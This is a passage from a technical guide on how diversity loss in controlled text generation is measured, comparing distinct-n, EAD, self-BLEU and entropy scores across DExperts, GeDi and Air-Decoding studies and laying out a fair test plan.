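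EAD also barely changes Dist-1 at the scale of most tests of decoding-time control. Twenty-five continuations of 15 words make 375 words, and drawing 375 words uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 30,522 should produce about 373 different ones. The corrected score is therefore only 0.6% higher than plain Dist-1. Real text starts repeating common words long before the vocabulary runs out, but the formula doesn't account for this because it assumes all words are equally likely.

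In an example from *Measurement Card for distinct*, the documentation of the team's scoring tool, four short sentences totaling 17 words score 0.8235 on Dist-1 and 0.8237 on EAD. The card advises against scoring small groups of sentences because the result depends on their number and length. In a second example, the tool takes its vocabulary from eight short sentences containing 28 different words, and text with a Dist-1 of 0.65 gets an EAD of 0.99. With a vocabulary of 30,522, its EAD would also have been 0.65.

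*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) applies the correction to n-grams of length 1 to 5 and averages the results, using the size of the model's token vocabulary as V for every length. There are vastly more possible bigrams than tokens, so a long, varied text can contain more different bigrams than the formula's expected count and score above 1. The paper caps these scores at 1, which hides any differences between texts that would score higher.

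For small groups of continuations, a simpler fix is to truncate every text to the same number of words and score the same number of texts in each group.

### Why short text scores lower on Dist-3

Length also has an effect in the opposite direction. A continuation of L words contains only L − 2 trigrams, so if the divisor is the number of words, then

Dist-3 ≤ (L − 2)/L

The maximum Dist-3 is 0.90 for a 20-word continuation, 0.87 for 15 words, 0.80 for 10 and 0.60 for 5. Pooling continuations doesn't raise this maximum unless the code joins the end of one to the start of the next. A method that shortens its output from 15 words to 10 can therefore lose 0.07 on Dist-3 without repeating anything. Its Dist-1 would probably rise because shorter text repeats fewer common words.

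Dividing by the number of trigrams removes the ceiling. So does padding, in which the code adds start markers to each sentence so that it has as many trigrams as words. Papers rarely spell out which they used, but the scores can give it away. The four sentences in the *Measurement Card for distinct* are "Hi.", "I am sorry to hear that", "I don't know" and "Do you know who that person is?". They contain ten trigrams, all different:

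- Dividing by the 17 words gives 0.59.
- Dividing by the ten trigrams gives 1.00.
- The card prints 0.94, or 16/17, which is exactly what padding produces. Two of the sentences start with "I", so one padded trigram occurs twice.

The same four sentences can thus score anywhere from 0.59 to 1.00, depending on a line or two of code.

In the DExperts paper, Liu and colleagues say they divide by the length of the text, and their scores are consistent with this because Dist-3 is lower than Dist-2 for some methods. That would be rare if they divided each count by the number of n-grams of that size, since every repeated trigram begins with a repeated bigram. Their continuations have at most 20 tokens, or roughly 15 English words, so the highest possible Dist-3 is about 0.87. Ordinary GPT-2 already scores 0.85, so a more diverse method could barely score higher. DExperts without its expert scores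 only 0.73, which may be partly due to shorter output.

### Scores from different papers

Two later papers on reducing toxicity report the same three measures. *UniDetox* (2025) fine-tunes models on a small amount of specially generated text. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) subtracts a toxicity vector from the model's hidden state. Both include GPT-2 without any control, and all three papers limit continuations to 20 tokens.

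| Paper | Output scored | Prompts | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 10,000 non-toxic prompts | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Liu and colleagues | DExperts (large) | the same | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| *UniDetox* | GPT-2 XL | 940 statements about social groups | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Cho and colleagues | GPT-2 Large | 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxicity | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
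| Cho and colleagues | DExperts | the same | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Uncontrolled GPT-2 thus has a Dist-3 of 0.46, 0.85 or 0.95. The prompts differ, and in one case the model size does too, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of two.

Cho and colleagues say they divide by the number of generated tokens. With at most 20 tokens, that would limit Dist-3 to 0.90, so a score of 0.95 must come from a different calculation, perhaps dividing by the number of trigrams. They also seem to score one continuation per prompt instead of pooling 25, which would explain the much higher Dist-1.

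The low scores in *UniDetox* are more puzzling, because it follows the DExperts procedure of pooling 25 continuations per prompt. One possible explanation is that the scoring code counted the prompt as part of each continuation. Suppose 25 continuations of 15 words each would score 0.85 by themselves, which means about 319 different trigrams. Putting the same 18-word prompt in front of each one adds only 16 trigrams from within the prompt and at most 50 that span the prompt and a continuation. The pool now has 825 words but no more than about 385 different trigrams, so Dist-3 drops to 0.47 or a little lower.

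Another result in the same paper fits this guess. Adding a short safety instruction before the prompt lowered Dist-3 for GPT-2 XL from 0.46 to 0.34, and a long instruction lowered it to 0.21. Three other models showed nearly the same drops. *UniDetox* interprets them as a loss of diversity, but if the code counted the prompt, a longer prompt would also lower the score by about the same amount in every model. The arithmetic doesn't prove that the code counted the prompt.

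Self-BLEU has the same problem. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found no standard implementation and large differences between the versions in use. It also reports that Texygen's code may include each sample among its own references, which would give all three sets in the worked example a score of 1. Zhu, Lu and colleagues' published scores are below 1, so this error presumably didn't affect them, but the code is worth checking before reuse.

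Even correct implementations of self-BLEU differ in the longest n-gram they count. For one model in the *Texygen* paper, self-BLEU is 0.92 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.41 with up to five. Adding references can also raise the score, because each one is another chance of a match. Holtzman and colleagues used 4,999 references for each text, whereas the diffusion paper used four. That paper also multiplies its scores by 100, so its score of 55 corresponds to 0.55 elsewhere.

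Absolute scores are therefore meaningful only when compared with a baseline computed using the same code, prompts and sample size. Differences in counting alone may produce a gap of 0.4 between papers, but a gap as small as 0.03 within one paper may be informative.

### When the counts stay still

A score can also stay the same because two changes cancel out. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds and measured each resulting model with the same sampler. The experiment is a good test of the measures, although it studies repeated training rather than decoding-time control.

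Alongside the usual counts, Srivastava calculated Rényi entropies, a family of diversity measures that differ in how much weight they give to common words. If p(w) is the share of the text made up by the word w, then

H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ p(w)^α

At α = 0, the Rényi entropy H₀ is the logarithm of the number of different words in the text. At α = 2, it is H₂ = −log₂ Σ p(w)², which rises as two words chosen at random from the text become less likely to match. H₂ therefore depends mostly on how much of the text the most common words make up.

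The table shows the changes after nine rounds for three settings of the temperature that Srivastava used to generate the training text.

| Measure | T = 0.9 | T = 1 | T = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dist-2 | −0.485 | +0.024 | +0.335 |
| Dist-3 | −0.572 | +0.008 | +0.052 |
| rep-4 | +0.460 | 0.000 | −0.006 |
| Self-BLEU | +0.197 | −0.019 | −0.060 |
| H₀ (bits) | −2.91 | −0.81 | +0.88 |
| H₂ (bits) | −0.89 | +0.94 | +4.87 |

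At a temperature of 1, the first four measures barely change, and none changes in the same direction in all five repetitions of the experiment. Dist-1 does fall, by 0.065. The models have lost 43% of their different words, and their perplexity on human writing is 3.8 times what it was. But "the" has also gone from 4.9% of all words to 1.8%, so the remaining words are spread more evenly through the text. A smaller vocabulary tends to reduce the number of different n-grams, while more even word frequencies tend to increase it, which is probably why the four measures barely change.

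The counts can still be useful. At 0.9 they change sharply in the expected direction. A temperature of 1 happens to be close to the point where they switch from loss to gain, so a researcher who tested only that setting and reported Dist-2, Dist-3 and self-BLEU would conclude that diversity had not changed.

The amount of text also matters. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the models trained at a temperature of 1 used more distinct words than the original. They used fewer in four of the five repetitions at 5,000 words and in all five from 8,000 words upwards. A pool of 375 words per prompt is far too small to reveal missing rare words, so detecting them requires combining the output from many prompts.

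### Different words, same meaning

All of these measures compare words, but two texts can say the same thing in different words. Li, Galley and colleagues saw this when they added a technique that rewards outputs for differing from one another. It increased the variety of words but not of meanings, as in their example of "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue". These two replies share no bigrams, so their self-BLEU with m = 2 is 0, the best possible score.

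More varied wording does not guarantee better replies either. In the same study, human judges preferred replies from the team's best method, which had a distinct-2 of 0.270, to those from an older translation-based system, which had 0.351. The human ratings behind EAD don't help settle whether n-gram counts track meaning, because raters were instructed to judge lexical diversity, or variety of words.

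A common way to compare meanings is to run each text through an encoder, a model that turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measure semantic diversity for K outputs as

D = 1 − (2/(K(K − 1))) Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where eᵢ is the embedding of output i, the sum runs over all pairs, and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction. D is near 0 if all the outputs mean the same. For computer code they add a second encoder trained on code, since two programs can have the same structure but different variable names.

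Semantic similarity scores should catch paraphrases that n-gram counts miss, such as ten versions of the remark that visitors loved the reading room. But the scores depend on the encoder, and texts about the same subject can look similar even when they make different points, as Schaeffer and colleagues found for the "Artificial Hivemind" answers. Semantic scores therefore need a baseline generated without decoding-time control as much as distinct-n does.

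Very different sets of outputs can also have the same average over pairs. If nine of ten outputs are identical and the tenth has a cosine of 0 with each of them, 36 of the 45 pairs have a cosine of 1 and D is 0.2. D is also 0.2 for ten outputs that all differ slightly, with a cosine of 0.8 for every pair. Self-BLEU or pooled distinct-n would separate these two cases, because nine copies of one text share every n-gram. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring both wording and meaning. Loops need a separate measure, since D compares whole outputs with one another and does not count repetition within them.

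## How to set up a fair test of the damage

A drop in distinct-n can be attributed to decoding-time control only if nothing else changed between the controlled and uncontrolled runs. Some common decoder settings also suppress the damage, so the test can miss it.

### 1. Choose the prompts

Prompts should allow many good continuations, as "The new library opened on Saturday, and" does. A prompt like "The capital of France is" is a poor test of diversity loss because its good continuations vary very little even without control.

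The prompts should also vary in how much the control has to change the model's output. Liu and colleagues built such a set for sentiment by sampling 25 continuations from GPT-2 for each of 100,000 prompts and counting the positive ones. They kept 5,000 neutral prompts (12 or 13 positive continuations), 2,500 negative prompts (none) and 2,500 positive prompts (24 or 25). Steering toward positive sentiment after a negative prompt means overriding most of what the model would write, so the damage is likely to be worst there, and an average over all the prompts could hide it.

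Prompts that resemble the controller's training data may also understate the damage. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 ways of controlling a small model in English and four other languages. The intended effect mostly carried over to the other languages, but nine of the methods reduced fluency more there than in English.

The prompts used to choose settings should be separate from those used for scoring. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using the same English prompts they then scored it on, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look slightly too good.

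### 2. Fix the decoder

The main run should use sampling, with the same temperature and truncation rule for every method and for the baseline. Greedy decoding gives only one text per prompt, so it can't show diversity across samples, but it is worth a second run because it exposes loops. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of language models with some of their weights removed, reports a repetition-loop rate of 26.6% under greedy decoding and 5.9% under sampling. Replacing two tokens where a loop began cut these rates to 10.8% and 0.7%, so a small difference in decoding can determine whether a loop appears.

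Krause and colleagues had a good reason to use greedy decoding for GeDi. GeDi's filter sharpens the distribution, and sharper distributions tend to give better but less varied text, so sampling could have given GeDi an unfair advantage in a quality comparison. But greedy decoding also made it impossible to measure how much diversity GeDi loses.

They also gave every model a repetition penalty of 1.2, which makes tokens already in the text less likely, and found it necessary to prevent degeneration. The comparison between models is therefore fair, but it can't show how often GeDi would loop without the penalty. A penalty of this size can remove much of the repetition. In *VideoSTF* (2026), a test of models that describe videos, one model's repetition rate fell from 61% under greedy decoding to 36% with a penalty of 1.2 and 10% with 1.3.

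Liu and colleagues later sampled from GeDi using its recommended settings, including the repetition penalty. They list no penalty for GPT-2 or DExperts, and for PPLM they set it to 1, which has no effect. Their diversity scores for GeDi therefore reflect both the control and the penalty.

An and colleagues tested SWAI, their method based on word counts, at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95, with "an n-gram repetition penalty of 3". This probably means that no three-token sequence could occur twice. If so, rep-3 and rep-4, counted in tokens, would be zero at every control strength, however strongly the model tended to loop. Some of their texts were up to 1,000 tokens long, which would have been enough to reveal loops without the penalty.

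Aids like these can also do damage themselves. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) points out that they can't distinguish harmless reuse from the start of a loop, and that settings strong enough to prevent long loops often reduce diversity. A fair test therefore needs four runs: control off and on, each with and without the aid. The runs without the aid measure the damage from control, and the runs with it show what users would see if the developer kept it on.

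### 3. Generate the baseline and sweep the control strength

It helps to run the baseline (control strength zero) twice with different random seeds. The gap between the two runs shows how much results can differ by chance alone.

The controlled runs should cover at least five strengths, from barely noticeable to clearly too strong. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that people who use activation steering usually tune the strength ad hoc. The best value isn't obvious for logit biases either. In An and colleagues' tests of reading level, accuracy rose from 65% at a bias of 1 to 85% at 1.5, then fell at 2 and 2.5. Diversity may also change direction as strength increases, as entropy did in the four-token example.

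Liu and colleagues varied the strength of DExperts on 1,000 prompts, but they plotted control only against perplexity, so their curves don't show where diversity starts to fall.

Each model needs its own range of control strengths. *UniDetox* reports that DExperts without its expert, at a strength of 1.8, gave a perplexity of 69 on GPT-2 XL but only 26 on OPT-6.7B, a larger model.

### 4. Sample several continuations and equalise their length

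The common protocol, which Liu and colleagues used, is to generate 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each prompt. Twenty-five is reasonable because it gives 300 pairs to compare per prompt, but 20 tokens leave little room for loops. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 6.8% of open-ended generations, with repeated phrases that averaged 186 characters. Twenty tokens of English are roughly 80 or 90 characters, so a phrase of that length wouldn't fit even once.

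A practical compromise is to sample 25 continuations of about 100 tokens to measure diversity, and a few of about 500 tokens to check for loops. The model should be free to stop early. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) found that nucleus sampling produced loops in 95% of texts when models had to reach a fixed length, but in 50% when they wrote to a natural length.

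Control can also change the length of the output. Krause and colleagues found that detoxifying with GeDi sometimes produced very short samples that broke off mid-sentence. They suspect that GeDi could not assign high confidence to a text being non-toxic until the text had ended, which favoured stopping early. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), strong steering towards compassion with one method lengthened responses from about 360 tokens to 1,000.

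Distinct-n depends on length, so researchers should cut every text to the same number of words, say 50, before scoring. If 22 controlled and 20 baseline continuations of a prompt reach 50 words, researchers can compare 20 from each, provided they report how many fell short. Loop rates should be measured on all the texts, including the short ones, without cutting them. A looping model often runs to the token limit, so leaving out short texts would make loops look more common than they are.

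### 5. Score the text and resample the prompts

The scoring code should take only the continuations as input, not the prompt. It should calculate at least one measure of cross-sample diversity, such as pooled Dist-2, and one of within-text repetition, such as rep-4 or a loop test.

A fair test also has to measure how well the control worked. The classifier that measures this should be independent of the controller, or both may make the same mistakes. For topic control, Krause and colleagues trained GeDi on one half of a news dataset and the scoring classifier on the other.

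One popular measure of toxicity, the number of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, is a poor choice here because repetition lowers it. Suppose each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic. The chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic is 53% if they are independent, but only 3% if they are all copies of one text. A method could therefore appear to remove most of the toxicity just by repeating itself. The average share of toxic continuations is a better basis for comparing methods because it is 3% in both cases.

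Uncertainty should come from resampling prompts, because 25 continuations of one prompt are not 25 independent pieces of evidence. The usual technique is the bootstrap:

1. For each prompt, subtract the controlled score from the baseline score.
2. Draw as many prompts as there were originally, at random and with replacement, so that some occur twice and others not at all.
3. Average the differences for the prompts drawn.
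4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the confidence interval.

When prompts are resampled, each prompt keeps its full set of continuations. Resampling the continuations would put duplicates in the set, which would look like lost diversity. Resampling prompts causes the same problem for any score that pools text from all the prompts, such as the total number of different words. For those scores, it is safer to divide the prompts into ten groups, score each group separately and see how much the differences vary between groups.

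*UniDetox* reports the standard deviation over five random seeds for its toxicity scores, but not for distinct-n. This standard deviation shows how much the toxicity scores vary with random sampling, but not how much they would change with other prompts.

A statistically insignificant difference doesn't establish that control preserved diversity, so it is more informative to report the largest loss the data still allow. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports this kind of limit when testing whether models notice changes to their own hidden states. If the average loss in Dist-2 is 0.004 with a standard error of 0.003, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.004 + 1.645 × 0.003, or about 0.009.

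### Compare methods at equal control

A fair comparison plots diversity against control for every strength, because the ranking of methods can change with the level of control. Suppose that method A, at its recommended strength, makes 70% of continuations positive with a Dist-2 of 0.83, while method B reaches 90% with a Dist-2 of 0.79. If A's Dist-2 falls to 0.74 when its strength is raised to reach 90%, B is the better choice for anyone who needs that much control. The ranking could be different again at 80%. Yang and colleagues plot side effects against control in this way for adjustable methods, and end each curve where control peaks.

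For each competing method, including DExperts without an expert, *UniDetox* chose the strength that gave the least toxicity within a perplexity limit. For each model, it set this limit 10% above the highest perplexity that its own method had produced at two training settings.

Its published scores suggest that the limit was about 35 for Falcon-7B, whose perplexity without control was 10.7, and about 10 for LLaMA2-7B, whose perplexity without control was 8.6. The competing methods could therefore more than triple Falcon-7B's perplexity but raise LLaMA2-7B's by only about 16%. On GPT-2 XL, the rule led to a strength of 0.1 for DExperts, the weakest setting tried and a twentieth of what Liu and colleagues had used. The output at that strength was hardly less toxic than without control, so its diversity is weak evidence of how much diversity would be lost under effective control.

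A perplexity limit can also favour the wrong settings. Loops have low perplexity, so a method that loops can pass while one that produces varied but more surprising text fails. If researchers use perplexity to choose which settings to test for diversity, the results can't fairly show whether diversity measures detect damage that perplexity misses.

### Separate wanted from unwanted narrowing

A detoxified model should use fewer insults, so some loss of variety is intended. Three comparisons help to separate this from unintended loss.

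If the baseline almost never writes anything toxic after a prompt unrelated to toxicity, such as the first line of a recipe, detoxification has nothing to remove there, and any lost diversity is unwanted. This needs to be checked on the baseline's own output, because GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 52% of Liu and colleagues' 10,000 prompts, even though all the prompts were non-toxic.

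**Baseline texts that already have the attribute.** Another option is to sample extra baseline continuations and keep only the positive ones, which show how varied the model's positive writing is without control. If the controlled text is less varied, the difference is unwanted. On Liu and colleagues' neutral prompts, about half the continuations are positive, so 50 samples should yield about 25. The method is impractical for their negative prompts, which gave no positive continuations in 25 attempts.

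**Random reweighting.** An and colleagues shuffled SWAI's scores among the tokens to show that control depends on having the right scores. The shuffle lowered accuracy on reading level by 28 to 46 percentage points. The same shuffle can test whether a loss of diversity comes from the attribute or from disturbing the distribution in general.

For a fair test, the shuffled scores have to disturb the model as much as the real ones do, and using the same bias doesn't guarantee that. A bias of 1.5 on words with a total probability of 0.1 produces a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.20 nats. On words with a total probability of 0.01, it produces only 0.03, and reaching 0.20 would take a bias of about 2.6. Ferrara similarly argues that, in hidden states, a random vector tends to do less damage than a meaningful one of the same length, so random controls should match the effect on the output instead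 of the length.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for matching whole texts. The divergence for a text is the expected sum of the next-token divergences along the text the controlled model writes. In practice, the researcher compares the controlled and original distributions at every step, averages the divergence per token, and adjusts the strength of the shuffled scores until their average divergence matches that of the real scores.

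The earlier formula dKL/da = a Var(s) implies that the divergence is roughly a² Var(s)/2 when the strength a is small, so its square root grows in proportion to a. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this to estimate effects at equal divergence by interpolating linearly between the strengths it tested. At high strengths the approximation fails, and matching the divergence takes trial and error.

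The shuffle should stay fixed during generation, because fresh noise at every step wouldn't keep favouring the same words and so would rarely cause a loop. It should also swap scores only between words of similar frequency. Otherwise the real scores might favour common words while the shuffled scores favour rare ones, which can push entropy in opposite directions. It is better to use several shuffles, since any single one might happen to favour a very common word such as "the".

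Suppose that pooled Dist-2 is 0.84 for the baseline, 0.82 for its positive continuations, 0.83 with shuffled scores and 0.76 with the real control. Choosing positive text accounts for 0.02 of the total loss of 0.08, and the other 0.06 is unwanted. Shuffling the scores creates an equally large but random disturbance and lowers Dist-2 by only 0.01, so the unwanted loss probably comes from the real scores, which may favour too few words.

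### Reporting checklist

- The model, the source and number of prompts, and which prompts the researchers used for tuning.
- Temperature, truncation rule and any repetition penalty or n-gram ban, listed separately for every method and the baseline.
- Every control strength tested, with the results for each.
- The number of continuations per prompt, the token limit, the share of texts that ended early and the number of words scored.
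- The exact formula for each measure, including the divisor for distinct-n and the longest n-gram for self-BLEU.
- The average share of continuations with the wanted attribute, and the classifier that judged them.
- Differences from the baseline, with confidence intervals from resampling prompts.
- Results for unrelated prompts, for baseline texts that already have the attribute, and for random reweighting, with the divergence of each controlled run.
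- Complete sets of continuations for a few randomly chosen prompts.

### A worked test plan

This plan tests one method that makes text more positive. It uses 200 neutral prompts and 100 unrelated ones, such as the first lines of recipes and repair instructions. A pilot on 50 other prompts sets the range for the five control strengths. The baseline is the sixth setting.

| Run | Prompts | Settings | Continuations per prompt | Token limit | Total continuations |
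|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity, sampled | 300 | 6 | 25 | 100 | 45,000 |
| Three shuffles at one strength | 300 | 3 | 25 | 100 | 22,500 |
| Extra baseline | 200 | 1 | 50 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Loops, sampled, with and without a repetition penalty | 200 | 12 | 5 | 500 | 12,000 |
| Loops, greedy | 200 | 6 | 1 | 500 | 1,200 |

The extra baseline brings the total to 75 uncontrolled continuations for each neutral prompt. About 37 of these should be positive, so most prompts can supply 25. Half of the extra texts can also serve as the second baseline.

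The plan needs 90,700 continuations and at most 14.4 million tokens. Liu and colleagues' protocol uses 10,000 prompts, so testing one method at one strength takes up to 5 million tokens.

Two hundred prompts are enough to detect a moderate loss of diversity. If the change in Dist-2 has a standard deviation of 0.08 across prompts, the standard error is 0.08/√200, or about 0.006. The 95% interval then extends about 0.011 either side of the average, so a loss of 0.03 would be clearly distinguishable from zero.

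Loop rates will be less precise. If 5% of the 1,000 long texts at one setting loop, the interval is about ±1.4 percentage points when the five continuations of each prompt loop independently. If either all five loop or none do, there are effectively only 200 observations and the interval widens to ±3 points. Adding prompts narrows the interval in both cases, but adding continuations per prompt helps only to the extent that they differ in whether they loop.

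## What the measures show for discriminators and expert models

In 2021, Liu and colleagues used DExperts to make GPT-2 Large less toxic and measured distinct-n for every method they tried. They sampled 25 continuations of at most 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. The experiment is still a useful reference point because it was large and compared several methods under one protocol, although GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

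### The detoxification experiment

In the table, "toxic" is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. "Small" and "large" refer to the size of the expert and anti-expert.

| Method | Toxic | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no control | 52.0% | 25.45 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DExperts (large) | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
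| DExperts (small) | 11.8% | 38.20 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DExperts (anti-expert only) | 19.1% | 52.02 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that DExperts fully preserves diversity when the experts are medium or large, and the scores support this for variety of wording. If the continuations average about 15 words, each prompt's pool contains about 375 words, and a drop of 0.01 in Dist-2 means about four fewer different bigrams out of roughly 320. The scores are rounded, so the true drop could be nearly 0.02, which is still small. The version with small experts lost slightly more, about 0.03 on Dist-2.

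"Fully" is harder to justify, because distinct-n can miss a large change in what the text is about. In the same paper's second experiment, on sentiment, the positive expert was a model tuned on about 5,000 movie reviews. When used on its own, it tended to write about movies whatever the prompt, yet its Dist-2 was 0.86, slightly higher than GPT-2's 0.84. DExperts subtracts an anti-expert tuned on the same kind of text, which should cancel much of the bias toward movies, but distinct-n could not confirm that it did.

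The continuations are also too short to show much about loops. When the team applied DExperts to GPT-3 Ada, which they could use only through OpenAI's API, they reported toxicity but no diversity scores.

### How much of the drop is length?

The version without an expert has the biggest drop in Dist-3, from 0.85 to 0.73. Shorter output could cause part of this drop, because short texts score lower on Dist-3. Liu and colleagues don't report output lengths, but the gap between Dist-2 and Dist-3 offers some evidence on this.

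Every repeated trigram begins with a repeated bigram, so a pool of text can't contain more repeated trigrams than repeated bigrams. If the continuations without an expert averaged 15 words, like GPT-2's, each pool of 25 would contain 350 bigrams, 300 of them distinct, and 325 trigrams, about 274 of them distinct. That makes 50 repeated bigrams and 51 repeated trigrams, which is impossible. Rounding could explain this, but only if almost every repeated bigram began a repeated trigram. By the same calculation, GPT-2's own output had about 31 repeated bigrams and only 6 repeated trigrams.

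The output was therefore probably shorter. The next table shows how much repetition the published scores imply at different average lengths.

| Method | Assumed words per continuation | Repeated bigrams | Repeated trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15 | 9% | 2% |
| Anti-expert only | 15 | 14% | 16% (impossible) |
| Anti-expert only | 12 | 13% | 12% |
| Anti-expert only | 10 | 11% | 9% |
| Anti-expert only | 8 | 9% | 3% |

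If the generated text were eight words long, its length alone would explain nearly all of the drop in both scores. But Dist-1 usually rises in shorter text, and here it stayed at 0.58. So the control probably both shortened the text and narrowed its vocabulary. The published scores don't show how much each change contributed.

The sentiment result looks more like a pure length effect. Without an expert, Dist-1 rose from 0.58 to 0.65 while Dist-3 fell from 0.84 to 0.78. Continuations of about ten words would produce roughly these scores with hardly any extra repetition.

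GeDi's small drop in diversity in the detoxification test could be entirely due to length. If its continuations averaged 13 words instead of 15, a Dist-2 of 0.84 and a Dist-3 of 0.83 would correspond to the same amount of repetition as in GPT-2's text. This is plausible, since Krause and colleagues noticed very short samples when detoxifying with GeDi. But GeDi was also the only method with a repetition penalty, which may have hidden some loss of diversity and helped raise its Dist-1 to 0.62.

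### Human ratings and sentiment

Human judges compared DExperts (large) with GPT-2, GeDi and two other methods on 120 of the prompts. Three people judged each of the 960 pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from another method, and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more relevant to the prompt. They found DExperts less toxic than the other four methods and as fluent as GPT-2, even though its perplexity was 27% higher.

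These ratings are good evidence of the quality of single continuations, but they don't measure diversity. A judge who sees one continuation from each method can't tell whether the other 24 are nearly the same. The study also left out the version without an expert, so it can't show whether readers would have noticed the drop in Dist-3.

On sentiment, DExperts again kept its diversity scores close to GPT-2's. With large experts, 94% of its continuations of neutral prompts were positive, compared with 50% for GPT-2, while Dist-2 and Dist-3 each fell by only 0.01. Perplexity rose from 29 to 46.

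GeDi lost much more diversity when steering toward positive text than toward negative text. For positive text, its Dist-2 fell to 0.80 and its Dist-3 to 0.79, although its repetition penalty should have raised both scores. For negative text, the scores were 0.84 and 0.82. A single figure for GeDi's diversity loss would therefore be misleading, even for one base model and one pair of attributes.

### Attribute collapse

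Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Air-Decoding* that above some critical control strength, fluency drops rapidly and the text becomes unusable. They call this attribute collapse and blame scores that favour attribute words far too heavily over ordinary ones.

Their example is a positive continuation of "The painting". A model of positive text gives "good" a probability of 0.10 and "of" a probability of 0.03. A model of negative text gives them 0.01 and 0.05. Bayes' rule turns these into attribute scores:

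- "good": 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.909
- "of": 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.05) = 0.375

The method raises these scores to the power of the control strength. At a strength of 10, this favours "good" over "of" by a factor of about 7,000, so the model is likely to write "The painting good".

Air-Decoding replaces each probability p from the two attribute models with −1/ln p before applying Bayes' rule. This preserves each model's ranking of the tokens but brings their values closer together. The scores become 0.667 for "good" and 0.460 for "of", and the factor between them at a strength of 10 falls from 7,000 to about 40.

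That can't be the whole explanation, because the main sentiment test used a strength of 140, at which even the repaired scores in the example would favour "good" by a factor of about 10²². Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established why the repair works.

They have some evidence about what the repair changes. At each step, they listed the 200 most probable tokens under GPT-2, under the attribute scores and under the final distribution. At high strength without the repair, only about two tokens in the final list (1%) also appeared in both other lists. With the repair, about 20 did (10%). The repaired method therefore had more tokens to choose from that suited both the sentence and the attribute.

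The team then compared it with GeDi and DExperts on GPT-2 Medium. They generated 50 positive and 50 negative continuations for each of 15 prompts, and every text was 50 tokens long. Three people rated the fluency of 100 texts from 1 to 5.

| Method | Correct sentiment | Perplexity | Human fluency | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 94% | 169.9 | 2.60 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
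| DExperts | 95% | 52.0 | 3.02 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Air-Decoding | 97% | 26.7 | 3.96 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The three methods reached similar levels of control, so this comparison is fairer than most. DExperts had the most varied wording, but raters found Air-Decoding much more fluent. The table has no row for GPT-2 without control, so we can't tell from it how much diversity each method lost.

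These scores aren't comparable with the ones from 2021 either. A 50-token text with a Dist-1 of 0.13 would contain only about half a dozen different words, so the team must have pooled many texts to calculate the score. They also ran GeDi at a strength of 160, while Liu and colleagues used the recommended 30. GeDi's poor results here show how it performs under very strong control, not at its usual setting.

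The samples of collapsed text contain both repetition and nonsense. One text from GeDi repeats "Graceland blues" amid made-up words, and one from DExperts keeps repeating "waste of time". Made-up words raise Dist-1 and repeated phrases lower Dist-3, which may be why GeDi scores higher than Air-Decoding on Dist-1 but lower on Dist-3. Several of GeDi's samples on news topics end in a long run of exclamation marks. The exclamation mark is the first entry in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the cause could be a numerical error that makes the code default to the first token, rather than repetition by the model itself.

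### Diversity loss after the repair

Zhong and colleagues also measured distinct-n for Air-Decoding at 14 strengths. These four show the trend:

| Control strength | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 0.844 |
| 50 | 0.142 | 0.595 | 0.831 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.572 | 0.807 |
| 140 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.785 |

Perplexity stayed within a stable range as control strength increased, which was the purpose of the repair. Diversity still fell steadily, by about 9% on Dist-2 and 7% on Dist-3. Someone who looked only at perplexity would have concluded that, after the repair, stronger control did almost no harm to the text.

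This is better evidence of lost diversity than the drop in the 2021 experiment, because all the texts had the same number of tokens. Zhong and colleagues suggest that strong control concentrates the attribute scores on high-probability tokens, so sampling picks the same words more often. That fits the entropy formula, in which narrowing eventually dominates as strength increases. Distinct-n still doesn't separate repetition within a text from repetition across texts. The sweep also covers only the repaired method, so it doesn't show whether diversity would fall faster or rise during an actual collapse.

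### Varying the strength at each step

Air-Decoding changes the scores but applies the same strength to every word. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, vary the strength instead. They raise both the language model's probabilities and the attribute probabilities to powers that depend on entropy:

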